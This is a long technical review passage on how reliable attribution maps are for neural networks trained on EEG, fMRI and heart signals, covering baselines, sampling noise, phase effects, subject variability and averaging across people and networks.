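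On the same recordings, the zero-baseline maps for the two groups looked alike, even though evidence for one group should be evidence against the other. The Shapley maps were roughly opposite. Shapley values depend on the replacement recordings, so Kawai and colleagues go too far in treating them as the true contributions. A researcher who wants to know what distinguishes two groups can more simply subtract one group's average map from the other's. If both maps explain the same class score, this cancels the baseline term completely in a network that keeps electrodes separate, and perhaps partly in one that mixes them.

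### Random samples and impossible recordings

LIME's sampling noise depends on how many pieces it scores. Cutting a one-second recording from 64 electrodes into 100 ms stretches gives 640 pieces. With 1,000 random combinations of these pieces, LIME has to estimate 640 coefficients from 1,000 outputs, so the scores will be very uncertain. Halving the noise takes about four times as many combinations. Fixing the random seed makes the map repeatable but does not reduce the error, so it is better to run LIME several times with different seeds and report the spread.

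Sampled Shapley values have the same problem, but it can be small when there are few scores to estimate. With 1,000 samples per electrode, Kawai and colleagues' sampled values correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with their Shapley reference. Scoring every value separately takes far more computation. Using 1,000 samples for each of the 8,192 values in one trial of the target-picture experiment would require running the network at least 8.2 million times.

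Occlusion need not involve chance, but it gives the network recordings that no brain produces. For example, if a 10 Hz wave with an amplitude of 10 microvolts is sampled 128 times a second, setting a stretch to zero from a crest onwards creates a jump of 10 microvolts between two samples. That is about twice the largest step in the wave itself. A network that uses fast activity, such as that from muscle tension, may respond to the jump. The occlusion score then combines the effects of removing the wave and adding the jump, and moving the patch by 25 ms changes the size of the jump.

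*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) discusses two remedies for the same problem in tests of attribution maps. One is to retrain the network on recordings with the important parts removed, but then the test evaluates a different network from the one that produced the map. The other is to include damaged recordings in the original training data, so that the network learns to handle gaps. This seems the better solution for occlusion maps too, as long as the researcher plans it before training.

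### A rhythm has no fixed place in time

Some features cannot have a stable temporal profile even if the network and the attribution method are perfect. Suppose a network measures the strength of a 10 Hz rhythm regardless of its phase, meaning where in the cycle the wave starts. A simple way to do this is to compare the recording with a cosine and a sine:

$$f(x)=\Bigl(\sum_t x_t\cos\omega t\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_t x_t\sin\omega t\Bigr)^2.$$

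For a wave $x_t=a\cos(\omega t+\varphi)$ that fills the window with a whole number of cycles, the derivative at time $t$ is $aT\cos(\omega t+\varphi)$, where $T$ is the number of samples. Gradient times input is therefore

$$R_t=a^2T\cos^2(\omega t+\varphi)=\frac{a^2T}{2}\bigl[1+\cos(2\omega t+2\varphi)\bigr].$$

The attribution map peaks at every crest and trough of the wave and is zero wherever the wave crosses zero, although the network depends on the whole rhythm. If the same rhythm arrives 25 ms later in another trial, the second map peaks where the first is zero. The two maps correlate at −1, even though the network gave the same output for the same reason in both trials.

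Averaging over trials with random phases cancels the cosine term and leaves a flat temporal profile. The signed gradient alone averages to zero. The flat profile correctly shows that no moment matters more than another, but it doesn't show that the network uses a 10 Hz rhythm. If the rhythm comes in bursts at a fixed delay after an event, the average map follows the strength of the burst, so it preserves the burst's timing but not the rhythm's phase. Averaging a single map over 50 ms, half a cycle of the rhythm, also removes the ripple. The 39 ms smoothing of the drowsy driver's map would have reduced the ripple from a 10 Hz rhythm to about a quarter of its size.

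Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, take a more direct approach and assign the scores to frequencies. Their method, cross-domain integrated gradients, first applies a transform $T$ that turns the recording $x$ into components $z=T(x)$. With the Fourier transform, each component is a complex number that holds the amplitude and phase of one frequency. The method then moves from a baseline $z'$ to $z$ in small steps, converts each intermediate point back into an ordinary recording and gives it to the unchanged network. Component $k$ receives

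$$R_k=2\int_0^1\mathrm{Re}\left[\frac{\partial f(T^{-1}(z))}{\partial z_k}\bigg|_{z'+\alpha(z-z')}(z_k-z'_k)\right]d\alpha,$$

where Re takes the real part. The scores still add up to the change in the network's output.

Kechris and colleagues show how this works on a small network they built by hand to separate waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz. One filter passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz, the other passes frequencies above it, and the network averages the positive part of each filter's output. Ordinary integrated gradients highlighted time points at regular intervals, which revealed little about how the network worked. The frequency map highlighted 1 Hz for one class and 4 Hz for the other. For a single wave of amplitude $a$ and a filter that scales it by $b$, the score is $ab/\pi$, which doesn't depend on the wave's phase and so stays the same when the wave is shifted in time.

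The method also helped explain errors in a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. In a window where the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, the highest scores were at the heart's frequency and twice that frequency. In a window where it was off by 27 beats per minute, the highest scores were at frequencies unrelated to the heart, probably caused by movement. Across 15 people, deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by an average of 66 beats per minute, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points and 9 for random frequencies.

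The gap between 66 and 10 exaggerates the advantage of the frequency maps. A heartbeat signal concentrates its energy in a few frequencies but spreads it over all time points, so removing 3% of the frequencies can destroy far more of the signal than removing 3% of the time points. Deleting the strongest frequencies without using any map would have been a harder comparison than deleting random ones.

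Kechris and colleagues used independent component analysis (ICA) to separate EEG recordings into sources, such as seizure activity and muscle tension, and scored how much each source contributed to a seizure detector's output. Keeping only the highest-scoring source changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for a random source. Deleting the highest-scoring source changed it by 0.18, compared with 0.01 for a random one. Both comparisons suggest that the scores reflect what the detector uses. But ICA estimates different sources from different recordings, so researchers must match the sources before comparing maps.

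These experiments test faithfulness rather than agreement between maps, and the argument for greater stability relies mainly on the mathematics of phase. The researcher also has to choose a suitable transform, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce a clean-looking but misleading map.

### Tests with known answers

In real EEG, nobody knows exactly which values carry the information. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) therefore made 70 artificial datasets, most with 50 features and 50 time steps. They usually marked one class by adding a constant to a block of values and the other by subtracting it. They then tested ten attribution methods on recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks that classified more than 95% of cases correctly.

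Most combinations of network and method failed to isolate the informative block. They often found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every feature there. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of attribution method. For the LSTM, altering the highest-scoring values lowered accuracy about as much as altering randomly chosen values.

The confusion between time and features is easy to explain if the first layer combines all features at each time step. The derivative for feature $i$ at time $t$ is then $\sum_k w_{ik}d_k(t)$, where $w_{ik}$ is the weight from the feature to unit $k$ and $d_k(t)$ is the unit's influence on the output. When the units have a large influence at a time step, every feature with a sizeable weight gets a large gradient, whether or not it is informative then. When Ismail and colleagues treated the same data as images and used an ordinary image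 network, the maps did distinguish the informative features.

One proposed remedy is temporal saliency rescaling. It masks each time step in turn and measures how much the whole map changes. Within the important steps, it does the same for each feature, then multiplies the time-step score by the feature score. This made the maps much more accurate, but a recording with 250 time steps needs at least 250 extra maps. Masking can also create unrealistic inputs, although in artificial data one can fill the gaps by sampling from the known distribution.

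Results on simulated EEG suggest that the negative verdict was too broad. *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, 2023) used a model of the head to generate one-second recordings at 62 electrodes. In the test of timing, the network had to distinguish a positive wave at about 60 ms, one at 900 ms, a negative wave at 500 ms and the same negative wave from another part of the brain, with 10,000 trials per class. Adding background activity lowered accuracy from 99.5% to 73.7%, where chance was 25%.

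Of the 12 attribution methods, DeepLIFT placed the largest share of its scores on the true wave, followed closely by LRP and gradient times input. GradCAM located the wave poorly in time because it works on a late layer, where four rounds of pooling had reduced 250 time points to about 15. It was the best method for finding which electrodes recorded the signal, except in the noisiest data. A researcher could reasonably use one method for the channel profile and another for the temporal profile.

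Plain saliency maps changed little when Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal randomised the class labels or the network's weights, so these maps are poor evidence about either. Saliency maps were the most common method in their survey of 33 EEG studies that explained a network.

### Good on average

An attribution method can score well on average and still produce many bad maps. In the patch-deletion test of *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, with the largest patches, even the best methods had correlations for single trials of imagined movement that ranged from about 0.6 to 1 for EEGNet and from 0.2 to 0.8 for a second network. For drowsiness, the correlations stayed between 0.8 and 1.

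In one trial, the two networks' maps looked similar, but the correlations were 0.74 to 0.89 for EEGNet and only 0.09 to 0.59 for the other network. A reader could not have told from the similar maps that the second was unreliable. The study recommends testing each map and printing the result beside it, which is good advice for any map that a paper shows as an example.

Wei and colleagues found the same unevenness on artificial data. They altered the 15% of time points that DeepSHAP, a combination of DeepLIFT and Shapley values, ranked highest. The network's score fell by an average of 0.66 (on a normalised scale), but it barely fell for some recordings. In their examples, high attributions clustered on the informative part when the drop was large and were scattered across the recording when it was small. A small drop does not always mean a bad map, because some recordings are so clear-cut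 that the network stays confident even with 15% of the points altered. Wei and colleagues recommend looking at the whole distribution of drops, including its skewness, before trusting a method on single cases.

The outcome of such a test also depends on how the researcher alters the recording. If the network is roughly linear near the recording, setting values $x_i$ to zero lowers the output by about $\sum_i g_ix_i$, where $g_i$ is the derivative of the output with respect to $x_i$. This is the sum of the scores from gradient times input, so the test favours that method and similar ones. The random noise in the ECG study favoured plain gradients instead, which probably explains part of why SmoothGrad came first there while saliency maps did poorly in the EEG test.

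Different tests of attribution maps can favour opposite classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, made eight datasets in which both classes contained the same kind of pattern, such as a pulse or a sine wave, at a random position. The pattern was twice as strong in one class in four of the datasets, and twice as long in one class in the other four. They checked whether the maps located the pattern and, separately, whether altering the highest-scoring points lowered the network's confidence more than altering the lowest-scoring points.

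In seven of the eight datasets, maps located the pattern better in the class with the stronger or longer pattern. But in six of the eight, maps for the other class scored better on the alteration test. Within each dataset and class, the correlation between the two tests was between −0.18 and 0.29, so a map that did well on one was not much more likely to do well on the other.

Faithfulness scores may differ between classes because a two-class network has to predict some class even when the evidence is gone. If it defaults to class B, removing evidence lowers the probability of class A but not of class B, however good the maps are. Similarly, in P300 data, a researcher can delete the wave from a target trial, but a non-target trial has no such wave, and the network may classify it by that absence. Averaging the two classes would hide these differences, so studies should report faithfulness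 for each class separately.

The known location of the pattern is not a perfect standard either. When the pattern was a longer or shorter step up in the signal, the maps for the longer step scored close to random. Baer and colleagues suspect that the maps focused on the edges of the step. The two edges are enough to determine a step's length, so a map that highlights only the edges could still be faithful to the network.

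### Five methods on EEG in depression

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, applied five attribution methods to networks that distinguish people with depression from healthy controls. They used 19-channel EEG recordings from 70 people in each group, cut into two-second windows. Five networks, each trained without one fold of participants, classified 91% of people correctly on average. They took the absolute values of the maps and averaged them over time, windows, people and folds, which left one score per electrode.

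Integrated gradients and GradCAM ranked the electrodes almost identically, with a Kendall's τ of 0.93. Integrated gradients also agreed closely with feature permutation (0.89), but DeepSHAP agreed less with the other methods (0.36 to 0.44). The 19 electrodes form 171 pairs. Integrated gradients and GradCAM ordered six of these pairs differently, while DeepSHAP ordered roughly 50 differently from each of the other methods. For unrelated rankings of 19 independent items, τ lies between about −0.33 and 0.33 in 95% of cases. The range is probably wider for electrodes, because neighbours record similar signals.

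The highest agreement, 0.93, is weaker evidence than it looks because the two methods seem to be closely related. GradCAM cannot separate electrodes in this network, so Šarčević and Frid supplemented it with gradient times input, which seems to be the source of its electrode scores. The agreement with permutation is better evidence, since permutation uses no gradients.

DeepSHAP used 40 random training windows as its reference, redrawn in each fold, while integrated gradients started from zeros or noise. The choice of reference alone may not explain the disagreement, because permutation also uses values from other windows and still agreed with integrated gradients. The integrated gradients also covered only correctly classified windows from people with depression, whereas DeepSHAP's scores came from test windows in general. Running every method on the same windows would show how much of the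 disagreement came from this difference in windows.

Changing the integrated gradients baseline made little difference to the electrode ranking, although it had a large effect in some of the networks that Kawai and colleagues tested. The heavy averaging may have reduced the baseline's effect. In this study, changing the attribution method could alter the electrode ranking, but no method made the scores noticeably more stable between folds, as the standard deviation was 55% to 58% of the mean for all five.

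The temporal maps were so unstable that Šarčević and Frid set them aside. One would expect this from resting recordings, where neither the windows nor the phases of the rhythms are aligned.

### Less variation, but of what?

Drawing more samples for LIME or Shapley values reduces variation without changing what the method estimates, and the only drawback is longer computing time. Summing signed scores over 50 ms or over neighbouring electrodes preserves their total but loses detail. Fixing the baseline makes maps comparable, but the chosen baseline may still be a poor one, so the analysis is worth repeating with a second. Averaging the rankings of several methods, as Šarčević and Frid did to obtain a consensus, can give too much weight to one definition of importance when some of the methods are closely related.

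SmoothGrad and absolute values are riskier, because they can make a map more stable while moving it away from what the network computes. The clearest evidence of such a trade-off comes from brain scans. *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2022) trained networks on three datasets, with 44, 44 and 58 people, to recognise what people were doing or feeling from functional MRI, which measures brain activity through blood oxygen. It compared each method's maps with a standard statistical analysis of the same scans and also tested whether the network needed the highlighted regions.

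Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and related methods generally produced maps closer to the standard analysis, while integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP were generally more faithful to the network. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend these three for understanding the network and the others for studying how brain activity relates to mental states. The first recommendation fits the results on simulated EEG. The second is harder to accept because the standard analysis already measures the relation between brain activity and mental states directly, and a map that resembles that analysis may add nothing about what the network learned.

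## Why do maps differ from one subject to another?

Two people's attribution maps can peak at different times because one brain responds later than the other. Cortical folding also differs between people, so the same patch of cortex can project its signal towards different electrodes. They may also do the task differently. If one presses the button with unusual regularity, a network trained on that person's data may rely more on the press than on the P300.

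Differences in the recording can also make maps differ between people. A shifted cap moves the response to other electrodes, and someone who blinks after each target gives the network an eye signal to use. Poor electrode contact weakens the signal. In a linear classifier, halving the signal halves every score from gradient times input, so a person whose signal is twice as strong counts twice as much in an average of the maps. Each map is also only an estimate. If it comes from 30 target trials, another 30 from the same person would have given a somewhat different map.

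Disease can change a map too, but comparisons between patients and healthy people are easy to get wrong. In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) explained networks that distinguish 34 people with major depression from 30 healthy controls. For one network, scores were highest at the back of the head in the controls' maps and at frontal and central electrodes in the patients' maps. But the controls' maps explain the score for "healthy", while the patients' maps explain the score for "depressed". Because the two probabilities add up to 1, the maps of these scores for any one recording are exact opposites. Consistent with this, electrodes at the back of the head had the most negative scores in the patients' maps. Explaining the same class score for everyone would show how much of the contrast comes from differences between patients and controls.

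### The same response, 40 milliseconds apart

A small difference in latency can lower agreement a great deal. Suppose two people's temporal profiles each consist of one bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation of σ = 20 ms, and the second bump comes d = 40 ms later. Their normalised overlap, which is 1 for identical bumps and close to 0 for bumps far apart, is

$$\frac{\int a(t)\,b(t)\,dt}{\sqrt{\int a(t)^2\,dt\,\int b(t)^2\,dt}} = e^{-d^2/(4\sigma^2)} = e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

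The Pearson correlation over a one-second window is even lower, at 0.32. Yet both people show the same response.

With σ = 100 ms, the same 40 ms delay lowers the overlap only to 0.96, so heavily smoothed maps can agree almost perfectly between people whose latencies differ by 40 ms.

Now suppose that latencies in a large group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 ms. The average profile is again bell-shaped, but its standard deviation is $\sqrt{20^2+40^2}$, or about 45 ms, and its peak is only 20/45, or 45%, as high as each person's. At half its height, the average profile is 105 ms wide, compared with 47 ms for each person's profile, so estimating the duration of a person's response from the average would more than double it. The profiles of two randomly chosen members of this group have an average overlap of 0.45.

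A researcher can test whether latency explains a low correlation by sliding one profile along the other to find the best match. For the two bumps above, this brings the overlap back to 1. But picking the best of many shifts also raises the agreement between unrelated profiles, so it is safer to choose the shift on half of each person's trials and measure agreement on the other half. If the second person's recorded brain response, averaged over trials, also comes 40 ms later, the delay in the map is probably real. Timing also varies in heart recordings, because the T wave follows the main deflection sooner when the heart beats faster.

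### Two sessions with the same person

A correlation of 0.5 between two people's maps could mean that the people differ or that the maps are noisy. Recording each person twice helps to separate these explanations, because different comparisons include different sources of variation:

| Source of variation | Two halves of one session | Two sessions, same person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation noise | yes | yes | yes |
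| Cap position, contact, tiredness | mostly no | yes | yes |
| Anatomy, lasting latency differences, chronic disease | no | no | yes |

If the sources of variation are independent, each correlation gives the share of variance that the two maps have in common. Suppose maps correlate at 0.70 between halves of a session, 0.60 between sessions and 0.45 between people. Then 45% of the variance belongs to a pattern that everyone shares, 15% is a lasting personal pattern, 10% is specific to the session and 30% is noise. Three-quarters of what a second session would reproduce (0.45 of 0.60) is common to everyone, so a correlation of 0.45 between people does not by itself indicate strong individuality. If the sessions had correlated at 0.90 instead, half of the reproducible pattern would be personal.

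Comparing the differences between people's maps with the differences between one person's sessions is fair only if every map comes from the same number of trials. If each person has a separate model, the researcher also has to train a new model for each session. Otherwise, retraining noise adds to the differences between people but not to those between sessions.

In *Adaptive Cortically Constrained EEG-Vision Alignment for Zero-Shot Brain-to-Image Retrieval*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that maps agreed very closely between people. Ten participants watched pictures in rapid succession, and a network used their EEG to pick the right picture out of 200. The method first estimates activity in predefined regions of the cortex. Wang and colleagues reduced each person's map to one score per region, combining all time points. The average correlation between two people's scores was about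 0.92 for both integrated gradients and the network's attention weights.

The figure needs a comparison within each person, which the data would allow because each participant saw each test picture 80 times. Part of the agreement may also come from the method. The researchers had no brain scans of the participants and used one template head for everyone, so any bias in the template towards a region raises that region's score in every profile.

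Networks trained and tested on the same person chose the right picture 56.7% of the time, but networks trained on the other nine people did so only 13.0% of the time, so the correlation of 0.92 also does not mean that the ten people's responses were interchangeable. The gap could come from timing, from patterns within regions or from the template's poor fit to individual heads. Region scores that combine all time points would not reveal any of these causes.

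### One model for everyone, or one for each person

When one model produces everyone's maps, the maps share features that come from the model. The extreme case is a linear classifier, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$. Its gradient is $w$ for every input, so all participants get the same saliency map, and their maps correlate at 1 regardless of their brain activity. Gradient times input varies with the recording, but an electrode with a weight of zero gets a score of zero for everyone, including a person whose response is strongest there.

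Thomas and colleagues raise a similar concern about brain scans, that a model trained on a group can use what it learned about the group when it classifies an individual. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad generally came closer than other methods to the standard analysis of the scans. This was true even of their maps for individuals, although the standard analysis covered the whole group. The linear case suggests that this may be partly because plain gradients can depend more on the network than on the person.

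A researcher can measure how much of the agreement between people's maps comes from the shared model by training it with two random seeds and comparing person A's map from one network with person B's map from the other. If these maps agree much less than maps from the same network, much of the original agreement came from sharing a network. Training a separate model for each person avoids this effect, but every comparison between people then includes retraining noise, and each model has less training data.

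Borra and Magosso (2021), in *Deep learning-based EEG analysis*, tried both schemes on the same 25 healthy people. Participants silently counted rare higher tones (targets) and ignored a common tone and equally rare natural sounds (distractors). Counting silently avoids the button press that complicated the target-picture experiment. After cleaning, each person had about 130 trials with common tones, 29 with targets and 29 with distractors. The network was a small version of EEGNet with 1,259 parameters, and the maps were signed gradients for the correct class, averaged over trials.

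In the shared scheme, each of the 25 models left out one participant (leave-one-subject-out), so any two models had 23 of their 24 training participants in common. Averaged over people, saliency for targets was highest at 0–100 ms and 400–650 ms after the sound, mainly at parietal electrodes. For distractors, it was highest at 300–400 ms and 750–850 ms, further forward on the head. The averaged EEG showed the P300 at similar times and places, with an early frontal part after distractors and a later parietal part after targets.

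The target window at 0–100 ms is too early for the P300. It may reflect early processing of the tone's pitch or an edge effect, since the input starts when the tone begins. All 25 models could share this edge effect, and averaging over people would then not remove it.

For the individual scheme, Borra and Magosso trained ten models per person, one for each fold of that person's trials, and sorted the 25 temporal profiles into four clusters. For targets, nine people had a narrow peak around 500 ms, eight had a broader one around 450 ms and five had a weaker rise between about 250 and 450 ms. The other three had no clear peak of this kind. For distractors, 14 people had peaks near 350 and 750 ms, three had the same two peaks slightly earlier, five had a single peak near 450 ms and three had very little saliency.

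The researchers set the number of clusters to four, so the procedure would have returned four even if the profiles had been pure noise. The clusters may well reflect differences in how people's brains respond, but testing this would require recording the same people again and checking whether they stay in the same cluster. If membership were random, with the same cluster sizes, about 29% would stay.

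The individual models were also less accurate. Their area under the ROC curve averaged 70.5%, compared with 76.2% for the shared models, probably because each individual model was trained on about 170 trials instead of about 4,500. Borra and Magosso caution that the small number of trials may have affected the individual maps.

They also found that one person's saliency maps varied much less from trial to trial than the EEG did, and they take this as a sign that the method brings out the P300 in single trials. But the maps may be consistent because they reflect the network rather than the brain's response on each trial. A linear classifier, for example, has the same gradient on every trial, even one in which the brain did not respond.

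### What too little data does to an individual map

*A Lightweight Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Network for P300 Decoding* (Borra, Fantozzi and Magosso, 2021) varied the amount of training data in a larger P300 dataset of 15 people with seven sessions each. It shows the maps for one participant in one session. The temporal profile from this person's own model was nearly flat with 192 training trials. With 576 or more, it concentrated on 300–550 ms and peaked at about 410 ms. A researcher who saw only the 192-trial profile might have concluded that this person had no P300.

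A second model learned from the other 14 people before learning from this participant. Its map showed the group's profile from the start and kept that shape as the participant's own trials were added, although the scores grew. Pretraining on other people therefore gives a cleaner individual map when data are scarce, but much of the map's shape comes from those other people's data.

One participant provides only weak evidence, and the profiles use absolute values, which turn noise into a flat background. Still, the individual models in the tone experiment had even fewer training trials than the model with the flat profile. They also had 60 electrodes instead of eight, though, so the two cases are not strictly comparable.

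Individual models can be more accurate than shared ones when there is plenty of data. On the full training set of about 1,280 trials per session, individual models had an area under the ROC curve of 83.5%, compared with 75.4% for shared ones. Sturm and colleagues also found that the shared network did worse than the individual one for six of ten people, but substantially better for the other four.

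Borra and colleagues used only shared models for their group maps because they expected individual models to pick up more personal and irrelevant features. This is reasonable for a group map, but it hides individual differences. They had also trained a separate model for each of the 105 sessions. Those models would allow the comparisons needed to tell personal patterns from noise, with 315 pairs of sessions from the same person and 5,145 pairs from different people.

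Individual differences are even harder to interpret in a small group. In *Spontaneous Spatial Cognition Emerges during Egocentric Video Viewing through Non-invasive BCI*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from people watching first-person videos and trained a network to estimate the camera's position and orientation from the recordings. Across the five people whose maps they show, the gradients for position were largest near central electrodes and those for orientation were largest towards the sides. This separation was clear in three people, but the two maps were more alike in the other two. They interpret this as a mixture of universal and individual strategies for representing space.

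They may be right, but the two exceptions could also be noise. Both estimates use features from the same early layers of the network, so a model that relied on only a few electrodes would produce similar maps for position and orientation. The participants' eyes may also have followed the moving scene in different ways. Even if the maps were perfect, a result of three out of five people is compatible with a true proportion from 15% to 95%.

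### People the classifier can't read

A network that has learned nothing about a person's responses still has gradients, so its map still has a peak. The location of that peak may depend more on the initial weights or a few unusual trials than on the person's brain.

Ding, Robinson and colleagues (2021), in *TSception*, trained networks for each of 32 people to recognise from EEG whether a music video had aroused them, with an average accuracy of 62%. They then compared the average channel profiles of the best-classified and worst-classified tenths, about three people in each. Mainly one parietal electrode mattered for the worst group, while frontal, temporal and parietal areas mattered for the best. They conclude that these three areas provide more information about emotion.

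But each person watched only 40 videos. With one prediction per video, the networks' accuracy averaged 64%, or 25.5 out of 40. If the two classes are equally common, guessing gets at least 26 right about 4% of the time. A typical participant's result is therefore on the border of what chance could explain, and the map for the worst three probably shows noise. It isn't evidence that their brains process emotion differently.

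Another problem is that the study ranked people by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A classifier that always answers "aroused" gets an F1 of 0.67 if the person found half the videos arousing and 0.89 if they found 80% arousing. The study's average was 0.63. Some of the "best" people may therefore have been those who found nearly every video arousing.

It is better to compare each person's accuracy with that of networks trained on shuffled labels, and to show the maps of people near chance separately. Dropping those maps without saying so would leave an average that describes only people with clear responses.

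Ma and Wang point out that an attribution can be faithful only if the model has learned something meaningful. They average only over samples that the network classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.7. This should remove many uninformative maps, but most of the remaining samples may come from people with strong responses, and almost none from people whose samples the network classifies at near-chance accuracy. Averaging within each person first, and reporting how many samples each person supplied, would address most of the problem of uneven contributions.

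### Whose maps appear in the paper

Papers often show individual maps for only a selection of subjects. *LI-DSN* (Yue, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows saliency maps of three "representative" people from each of three datasets, next to the average over everyone. The datasets contain 9, 12 and 15 people. There are 455 ways to choose three people out of 15, so even a very mixed group is likely to include three whose maps look alike. Borra and Magosso likewise chose one representative from each cluster when they compared saliency with the EEG of individuals, and Sturm and colleagues took their example single-trial maps from one person.

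Ding and colleagues do better by printing the arousal maps of all 32 participants in one figure, so readers can see how much people vary. A paper with room for only three maps could choose them by a fixed rule, such as taking the maps with the highest, lowest and roughly average correlation with the other participants' maps.

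## Does averaging recover a reliable pattern?

Most EEG papers base their conclusions on an average map. For example, *DSAINet* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows nine saliency maps from eight datasets, each averaged over all folds or all people, but doesn't report how much the maps varied between folds or people. An average can be reliable even if the individual maps hardly resemble one another. But averaging over people only removes differences between people, so an average over 40 people still contains everything peculiar to the network that produced their maps.

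### More people or more networks

Suppose each of R networks produces a map for each of n people. The score at time t for person i and network r is then a sum of four parts:

$$a_{ir}(t)=c(t)+s_i(t)+m_r(t)+e_{ir}(t).$$

Here c is the pattern common to all the maps, $s_i$ is what is peculiar to the person whichever network one uses, and $m_r$ is what is peculiar to the network whoever's recording it gets. The rest, $e_{ir}$, includes noise in the trials and quirks that appear only when this network meets this person. If the last three parts are independent, with variances S, M and E, then the average over all the maps deviates from the common pattern with variance

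$$\frac{S}{n}+\frac{M}{R}+\frac{E}{nR}.$$

With S = M = 1 and E = 4, this gives:

| People | Networks | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.005 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.240 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.135 |

Recording 960 more people barely reduces the variance, because differences specific to the single network still contribute a variance of 1. Training nine more networks removes 88% of the variance without new recordings.

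Researchers often check reliability by splitting the people into two groups, averaging the maps in each and correlating the averages. This check misses the problem when one network produced all the maps, because both groups share that network's quirks. If the common pattern also has a variance of 1 over time, the averages from two groups of 40 people will correlate at about 0.94. But if a second study records 40 new people and trains a new network, its average will correlate with the first study's at only 0.47. If each study averaged maps from ten networks of its own, the correlation between studies would be 0.88.

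If each person has a separate network, averaging across people also averages across networks. The variance is then (S + M + E)/n, or 0.15 for 40 people, almost as low as with ten shared networks. Each network has less training data, so the variance between networks, M, is probably larger, but even if it were 4 instead of 1, the total would be only 0.225.

Leave-one-subject-out also produces one network per person, but these networks share almost all their training data. Suppose half of M comes from the seed and half from the choice of training participants. With 40 folds and a different seed in each, averaging removes almost all of the seed's half but very little of the half from training participants, leaving a variance of about 0.64. Adding people to the training set reduces the half from training participants. New participants therefore help more if the networks are trained on their data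 than if they only contribute maps to the average.

The formula assumes that people's deviations cancel at every time point, which they don't if people differ in latency.

### Ten maps that barely agree

The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from research on psychological tests, gives the reliability of an average of k maps when single maps correlate at ρ:

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

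If single maps correlate at only 0.1, an average of ten has a reliability of 1/1.9, or about 0.53, which is its expected correlation with an average of ten other maps of the same kind. Averaging 36 maps would raise the reliability to 0.8, and averaging 81 would raise it to 0.9. These figures assume that the maps are independent draws from whatever the researcher wants to generalise to. If the maps come from ten people but one network, the 0.53 is the expected correlation with an average from ten new people and the same network.

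Averaging makes the group map more reliable without changing how much individual maps differ from it. At ρ = 0.1, the common pattern accounts for 10% of the variance in a typical person's map, so even a perfect estimate of that pattern would correlate with the person's map at only 0.32. A reliable group peak at 300 ms therefore gives little reason to expect one at the same time in any particular person's map.

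A person's map should always be compared with an average of other people's maps, because including the person's own map inflates the correlation. In this example, a person's map correlates at 0.23 with the average of ten other people, but at 0.44 with a ten-person average that includes it. Even if the ten maps had nothing in common, each would correlate at about 0.32 with their average.

An average correlation of 0.1 can also come from very different groups. Everyone may have the pattern weakly, or a third of the people may have nearly identical maps, correlating at 0.9, while everyone else's maps are noise. In the second case, a random pair has a one-in-nine chance of both coming from that third, so the average correlation is again 0.9/9 = 0.1. The average map has the same shape in both cases, but in the second it describes only a minority. A histogram of the pairwise correlations would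 distinguish them.

Measures of brain connectivity, which are not attribution maps, show a similar gap between groups and individuals. *Evaluating the reliability of functional near-infrared spectroscopy data* recorded 26 people twice with light sensors on the scalp and calculated how strongly each pair of channels varied together. The group's connectivity correlated at 0.97 between sessions. For individuals in one of the tasks, the correlation averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.95. Both sessions used the same people, so a new group would probably agree less well with the first.

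*Test-retest reliability of regression dynamic causal modeling* (Frässle and Stephan, 2022) estimated how strongly brain regions influence one another, using functional MRI from eight conditions. Group estimates were highly consistent between sessions, but the average ICC was only 0.24 to 0.42, depending on the condition. This ICC measures whether differences between people in the strength of a connection persist in the second session, so it can be low because the measurements are noisy or because people hardly differ. If people hardly differ, the group average would describe individuals quite well.

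### Feature weights in brain imaging

Studies that predict behaviour from brain scans offer a more direct test because they compare models trained on separate groups of people. In *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, Tian and Zalesky (2021) used samples of up to 400 people to predict sex and several measures of cognition from the connections between brain regions. The models' weights for these connections agreed poorly between independent samples. Dividing the brain into more regions made the predictions more accurate but the weights less reliable. Attribution maps may face a similar trade-off, since finer time resolution or more electrodes give a network more information but also more ways to distribute its weights.

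Agreement was also poor after the Haufe transform, which replaces each weight in a linear model with the covariance between that feature and the model's prediction. In principle, this should help when features are nearly duplicates. Two models that rely on different copies of the same signal have different weights, but if their predictions are the same, so are the covariances. The transform can't correct for differences between the predictions, which may be large with a few hundred people.

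Chen (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, found much better agreement with 2,600 participants. The Haufe-transformed weights reached average ICCs of 0.75 and 0.57 for two kinds of behavioural measure. The additional participants were in the training data, so they made the models themselves more alike. Few EEG studies have nearly that many participants. For a study with 40, the poor agreement at 400 is more relevant, although predicting cognitive ability from a scan is probably harder than detecting a P300.

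### A reliable pattern without a time axis

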